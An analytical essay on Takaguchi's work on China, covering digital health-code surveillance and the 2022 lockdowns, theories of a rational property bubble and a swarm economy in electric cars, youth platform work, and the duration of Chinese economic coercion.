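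An app could tell a household to stay in for seven days, but someone still had to take sick residents to a doctor. Caixin's *Reporter's Notebook* (2020) describes how Zhang Li waited nervously outside an apartment building in Wuhan in January 2020 for an elderly couple with high fevers. She had only a simple face mask. A community clinic in the city was sterilising its one protective suit with ultraviolet light so that staff could reuse it.

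Liu therefore attributes most of the control to an older system of managing society through immense manpower. Thornton (2023) also emphasises people, but gives technology a larger part. She argues that the party-state suddenly handed authority down to urban subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, and that a rapid build-up of technology then made these bodies more powerful. Her account seems the most convincing because it explains why the apps and the staff grew together. Local workers used the codes to decide whom to watch, and they also enforced them. Cong, a legal scholar who has studied the health code, likewise wants critics to address Chinese social conditions and dispel myths about the technology, in addition to raising general worries about privacy.

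### The lockdowns of 2022 and the end of zero-COVID

The hardest test of China's digital controls came in the spring of 2022, after Takaguchi had written the book. Shanghai locked down its roughly 25 million residents for about two months because the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it. The city had everything on Takaguchi's list for 2014, as well as health codes. The codes were meant to separate the few risky people from the many safe ones, but the city stopped relying on them for that purpose when it had to confine everyone.

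The codes remained in use, but their role changed as cities began to require frequent testing and the apps showed whether a person had complied. Star-Advertiser's *Even a die-hard COVID test advocate says China going too far* describes a network of testing booths meant to be within a fifteen-minute walk for millions of city residents. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou required tests as often as every 48 hours for public transport and some workplaces. Even Michael Mina, a former Harvard epidemiologist who had long campaigned for widespread testing, thought this excessive.

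Bao'an, where Fujioka has his company, went further that October. *Red, Yellow, Green*, an article in the *Made in China Journal*, reports that the district responded to a small outbreak by requiring a negative result from the previous 24 hours, displayed in the health code app, at every restaurant, bar and shop. Testing stations opened from six to ten in the evening in almost every gated community. The software could check a result in a second, but someone had to take the swab the night before, so by this stage more digital control needed more human labour.

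Events in 2022 gave fairly strong evidence that digital surveillance could control people's movements, at least while enough staff stood at the doors. It could even be used against people who posed no risk of infection. The Wire China's *Books for the WeChat Era* recalls that in Henan province the codes of people protesting about a bank fraud turned red without explanation, which hindered their protest. Saitō Naoto had feared this kind of abuse in 2020. Such surveillance could not control the virus indefinitely, however, and after protests in several cities in late November, the government abandoned most of the policy in early December. It also ended the itinerary code, which had recorded whether people had been to high-risk areas, as Asia Times' *China digitizing health care up and beyond Covid-19* explains.

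These events also bear on a choice Takaguchi poses in the book between two kinds of society. In one, free speech means the authorities are always late in countering false news about a disease. In the other, a dictatorship's censorship has the side effect of delivering scientifically correct health advice. He says he wants neither, and wonders whether a third kind could combine the good parts of both. But his description of the second overstates how reliably censorship favors accurate information. Police punished Li Wenliang for an accurate warning at the start of the epidemic, and at the end, officials who had stressed the danger of the virus for nearly three years began to stress how mild Omicron was. Some of that change reflected the variant, but its timing closely matched the change in policy.

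## China's slowdown, AI and his posts since 2023

When the government gave up zero-COVID in December 2022, Chinese house prices had already been falling for more than a year, and they recovered only briefly in 2023. Takaguchi and Kajitani, who had written the 2019 book on surveillance together, turned to the slowdown in *China as It Peaks Out* (ピークアウトする中国), published in 2025 in the paperback series Bunshun Shinsho. They base the book on two ideas, the swarm economy and the rational bubble. In a swarm economy, many firms rush into the same promising industry at once, which brings fast growth and then overcapacity. In a rational bubble, an asset's price exceeds the value of its income, but buyers still have reason to pay it because they expect to resell for more.

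Kajitani developed both ideas in talks and articles around the same time, including *中国経済と過剰投資問題* (August 2024), a lecture on how overinvestment moved from property to new industries. The economic theory is therefore easiest to follow in Kajitani's work, while Takaguchi's own contribution is clearer in his journalism.

### How a bubble can be rational

Suppose the rent from a flat justifies a price of 200, but the flat sells for 300. The other 100 is the bubble. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a buyer who left that 100 in the bank would have 103 after a year, so paying it for the flat makes sense only if the next buyer will pay a bubble of 103. That buyer will need 106.09 from the one after, and everyone in the chain can be acting sensibly.

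The bubble can last only while buyers' incomes keep pace with it. Each year, the ratio of the bubble to income changes by a factor of (1 + interest rate) / (1 + income growth). At an interest rate of about 3 percent, if incomes grow by 5 percent a year, the factor is about 0.98 and the bubble becomes easier to afford. If they grow by 1 percent, the factor is about 1.02 and the bubble doubles relative to income in roughly 35 years. Eventually buyers cannot pay, and anyone who expects this has a reason to sell today.

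In *ピークアウトする中国経済*, his slides for a Finance Ministry research institute, Kajitani (2025) gives an example in which such a bubble makes people better off. People work when young and live on their savings when old. The economy grows by 20 percent from one generation to the next, but bank savings earn only 10 percent. A young person who earns 1 million yen and saves half in a bank has 550,000 yen in old age. If she buys property with the 500,000 yen instead, she can sell it for 600,000 to the next generation, who earn 1.2 million yen and also put half into property. They can then sell it for 720,000. Each generation gets more than it would from a bank, even though the property produces nothing. A government bond that pays 20 percent has the same effect, because the government can repay each generation with money borrowed from the next.

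The property in this example works as a pension, and many Chinese families used their flats similarly. Kajitani (2024), in the monthly *Sekai* article *中国経済は日本化するのか*, explains that public pensions were too small to live on, so families relied on flats that kept rising in price instead. Better-off urban parents often bought a second flat for a son to live in after he married, expecting the couple to look after them later. Kajitani also cites research by Wei, Zhang and Liu, who found that house prices rose faster in regions with a higher proportion of men. A flat helps a man find a wife, which gave families another reason to keep bidding for one.

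This kind of pension needs the next generation to have more money to spend, and China is ageing quickly. In August 2020 the authorities also imposed "three red lines" on developers, limiting their debts relative to their assets, equity and cash. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, partly defaulted in December 2021, and in the summer of 2022 some buyers refused to make their mortgage payments. By late 2025, according to the Japanese foreign affairs magazine 外交 (2025), housing construction and sales had fallen to less than half their former level, and prices in the big cities were about 30 percent below their peak.

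Kajitani thinks the end of this transfer between generations became apparent in 2022, but the dates fit the credit squeeze at least as well. Average prices of new flats in seventy cities started to fall in September 2021, thirteen months after the red lines, and ageing works more slowly than that. Perhaps the regulators only set off a fall that was bound to come. The theory explains why prices could stay high for so long without anyone being foolish, but it is much less useful for dating the end.

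It does help explain why the slump has hurt consumption so much. The economist Richard Koo compared China to Japan in the 1990s, when companies stopped investing in order to pay down debt after their assets lost value. Kajitani answers that in China the damage falls mainly on consumers. A family whose flat loses value has lost part of its pension, so it spends less. In the first quarter of 2024, industrial output rose 6.1 percent from a year earlier, but retail sales rose only 4.7 percent.

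### Electric cars, from rush to overcapacity

Kajitani's main example of the swarm economy is the electric car. From 2013 the government paid carmakers a subsidy for each electric or other "new energy" vehicle they sold. Any maker could qualify, so the government enlarged the market without favoring any one company. Local governments also built charging points, and the country had 6.36 million by May 2023.

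The growing market attracted carmakers and suppliers, including specialist battery firms such as CATL. Competition and specialisation lowered prices, which attracted more buyers and, in turn, still more firms. Each firm's decision to enter can be reasonable even if together they build too much capacity. If ten companies see room for a million more cars a year and each builds a plant for 300,000, they end up with three times the capacity they need.

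By 2019 critics in China and abroad were complaining of overproduction. The government cut the purchase subsidy sharply, and makers looked for customers overseas. Kajitani cites the business magazine *Caixin Weekly*, which reported that Chinese carmakers used 62 percent of their capacity in 2017 and 48 percent in 2023. Only twenty companies were above 60 percent, and thirty-six were below 30 percent. Battery plants ran at about half their capacity, and solar panel makers could supply 2.5 times world demand.

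The car figures cover the whole industry. Some of the idle plants presumably made petrol cars that electric ones had replaced, which is a different problem from having too many electric car factories. Electric cars also made up a smaller share of exports in early 2024 than the debate suggested. China exported 1.324 million cars in the first quarter, of which 307,000, or 23 percent, were new energy vehicles.

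Kajitani doubts that subsidies alone explain how fast production grew and prices fell. He compares the boom with the *shanzhai* phones of the early 2000s, cheap imitations of famous brands made mostly around Shenzhen. Firms rushed into that business too, flooded the home market and then exported to Africa and the rest of Asia, with almost no government involvement. The comparison suggests that Chinese firms' habit of crowding into new markets is older than the current industrial policy.

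But he overstates the case when he cites the end of purchase subsidies in 2022 as evidence. His own slides reproduce estimates by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that show total support for electric cars hardly changing, from $45.8 billion in 2022 to $45.2 billion in 2023. Tax breaks grew from $30.3 billion to $39.5 billion and replaced most of the lost subsidy. Support per car fell from $13,860 in 2018 to $4,588 in 2023, so the industry was becoming less dependent on the state, but it still relied heavily on state support.

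According to another table in the slides, Chinese industrial support of all kinds was about 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, compared with roughly 0.5 percent in Japan and 0.4 percent in the United States. Kajitani nevertheless interprets Western complaints about overcapacity as a sign of a reversal of roles, in which China now has the advantages of a large home market that rich countries once had, and Europe and America are protecting their young industries as developing countries used to. He suggests that China could reduce the friction by limiting exports voluntarily, building factories in the West, finding other markets or raising demand at home.

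Overcapacity is also harder to reduce than it used to be. When state-owned steel mills produced too much, the government could order them to cut output or close. Most electric car and solar companies are private and harder to command. Kajitani leaves open the possibility that demand in developing countries will eventually use up the surplus.

### Savings in search of a use

Bank lending connects the two ideas. Chinese households save a lot and consume relatively little, which leaves a lot of money to invest, and for about twenty years much of it went into property. New property lending peaked around 2018 and 2019 and fell quickly from 2021, while loans to industry and green projects soared. Kajitani calls the property slump and the overcapacity in green industries two sides of one coin. A new battery factory adds to demand while workers are building it, but afterwards it adds to the supply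 of batteries.

He therefore wants the government to raise consumption, above all by improving social insurance so that people are secure in old age. Beijing announced large support in 2024, but most of it did not go to consumption. In November the finance minister promised 10 trillion yuan over five years for local governments' hidden debts. Kajitani pointed out that this exchanges one kind of public debt for another and does not directly stimulate the economy.

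Two years on, the imbalance looks worse. In *中国貿易黒字の新たな行き先*, Miao (2026) puts China's 2025 trade surplus at a record $1.2 trillion. In October 2026, Fukumoto (2026), in *内需が大きく落ち込む中国経済で起きている｢3つの二極化｣*, wrote that high-tech exports were soaring while domestic demand fell steeply, and that the government was still cautious about a large stimulus. This is roughly what one would expect from Kajitani's account.

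### Whether "peak" is the right word

Other economists had reached a similar conclusion on different grounds. Wright (2024), in *China's Economy Has Peaked. Can Beijing Redefine its Goals?*, argues that China's share of the world economy probably peaked in 2021, and that official figures have overstated growth. He attributes the peak to the end of an enormous credit expansion. A country's share can fall even while its economy grows every year, if other economies grow faster.

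The Seoul political scientist Cho Young-nam objected to the whole genre before the book appeared. In *또다시 등장한 '중국 위기론', 어떻게 볼 것인가?*, Cho (2024) distinguishes the claim that China will never overtake the United States from the stronger claim that it faces a crisis or even collapse. He suspects that both owe more to wishful thinking than to facts. His criticism of the stronger claim does not apply to Kajitani, who does not predict a collapse and credits Beijing with acting faster than Japan did. China was already considering putting public money into its big state banks in 2024, whereas Japan did not rescue Resona Bank until 2003, more than ten years after its bubble burst.

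Cho's suspicion is still a useful check on the book's title. Weak sales at home count as evidence for the swarm economy, and strong exports do too, since firms with spare capacity sell abroad. Because both good and bad news can support the idea, it needs some result that would count against it, such as a lasting rise in household spending without a new property boom, or factories filling their spare capacity while exports stayed flat.

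### Start-ups, gadgets and young workers

Takaguchi's reporting covers what the slowdown has done to companies and workers. The pieces on his author page at Tōyō Keizai Online are mostly about firms, as his earlier work was, but the mood has changed. In a 2025 article with the phrase "nothing but ruined buildings" in its headline, he asked why Chinese start-ups had disappeared and whether investment in them was over. He had followed these companies on site while investors were still rushing in. Those investors look like the swarm of carmakers in the book, but this comparison extends the book's idea, and he may explain the collapse differently.

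In January 2026, Takaguchi wrote about a robot toothbrush that a university spin-off took ten years to bring out, using it to show how hard it is to succeed with hardware. *Prototype City*, about Shenzhen, had stressed how cheap it had become to build a first version and learn from it. The two points are compatible, because a toothbrush on sale has to work every day in thousands of different mouths, whereas a prototype only has to work once on a bench.

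The March 2026 article is about young people who cannot find regular jobs and turn to platform work, such as delivering meals. Takaguchi argues that this is creating a Chinese version of Japan's "ice age generation", the people who finished their education during the hiring freeze after the bubble burst. Many of them took temporary jobs and never caught up, partly because Japanese companies prefer to hire new graduates. His earlier briefings treated platforms mainly as a way to match buyers with sellers more efficiently, while this article treats them as a source of quick income that may not lead to a career.

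It is hard to say how much of the harm comes from the platforms. Without them, some of these young people would have no work at all, so the real cause may be the shortage of better jobs. The comparison with Japan also depends on whether today's couriers move into ordinary jobs when hiring recovers, which nobody can know yet. If they do, they will have lost a few years, much less than Japan's ice age generation lost.

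### How long China stays angry

Takaguchi made his name as a reporter by visiting companies, but in July 2026 he and Itō Asei began a Tōyō Keizai column that uses papers from international academic journals to explain strange facts about China. Its name, *特色ある中国の「ヤバい」経済学*, plays on the Japanese title of *Freakonomics* and on the official phrase "with Chinese characteristics".

The first column, *中国の怒りは2年で｢消滅｣する……？* (Takaguchi and Itō, 2026), deals with economic coercion. Japan was then under Chinese pressure because Prime Minister Takaichi had spoken in parliament about a possible conflict over Taiwan. Takaguchi and Itō use data from academic papers and past cases to argue that such coercion has unexpected limits. The headline suggests, with a question mark, that China's anger disappears after two years. A shorter version published the same day also addresses how effective the pressure is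 and how long it lasts.

Kuno (2021), in *China's Economic Sanctions*, counted seventeen cases since 2010 in which China imposed or threatened sanctions, against ten targets including Japan, the United States, Norway and Mongolia. A list of cases doesn't show when the damage ends, so researchers have to estimate what trade would have been without the dispute. Suppose a country's exports to China fall from 100 to 80 after a dispute and return to 100 two years later. If the exports of similar countries without a dispute have meanwhile grown to 120, the country is still exporting less than it probably would have.

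The two-year average could also cover very different cases. Shoppers may forget a boycott within months, while an import ban lasts until an official lifts it. For a Japanese fish exporter, the type of pressure probably matters more than the average. Takaichi made her remarks in November 2025, so if the two-year figure holds for Japan, most of the economic effect should be gone by the end of 2027.

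### Writing on AI, and present posts

Takaguchi's recent writing on AI is about products and how people work with them. In February 2026 he wrote about an AI voice recorder from Alibaba, which he presents as a sign of how office work will change. According to the headline, Alibaba spent 90 billion yen on the Japanese version. That is a startling amount for one language version, and it may cover more than the device. Chinese firms used to beat foreign rivals by knowing their own customers better, so it is a reversal for one to spend heavily to suit Japanese customers. Takaguchi does not appear to have written about AI alignment or catastrophic risk from AI.

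As of July 2026 he was a visiting professor at Chiba University and a visiting researcher at Meiji University. He was still a visiting associate professor at Chiba when he gave his 2023 talk. His profile at the Japan Forum on International Relations lists his research subjects as gig work, AI and China's transformation into an "investor state". That term generally refers to a government that steers industry by buying stakes in companies, often through investment funds, as well as by issuing grants and orders. The subject is related to his question about start-ups, since founders who can no longer raise private money may have to turn to the state for funding.
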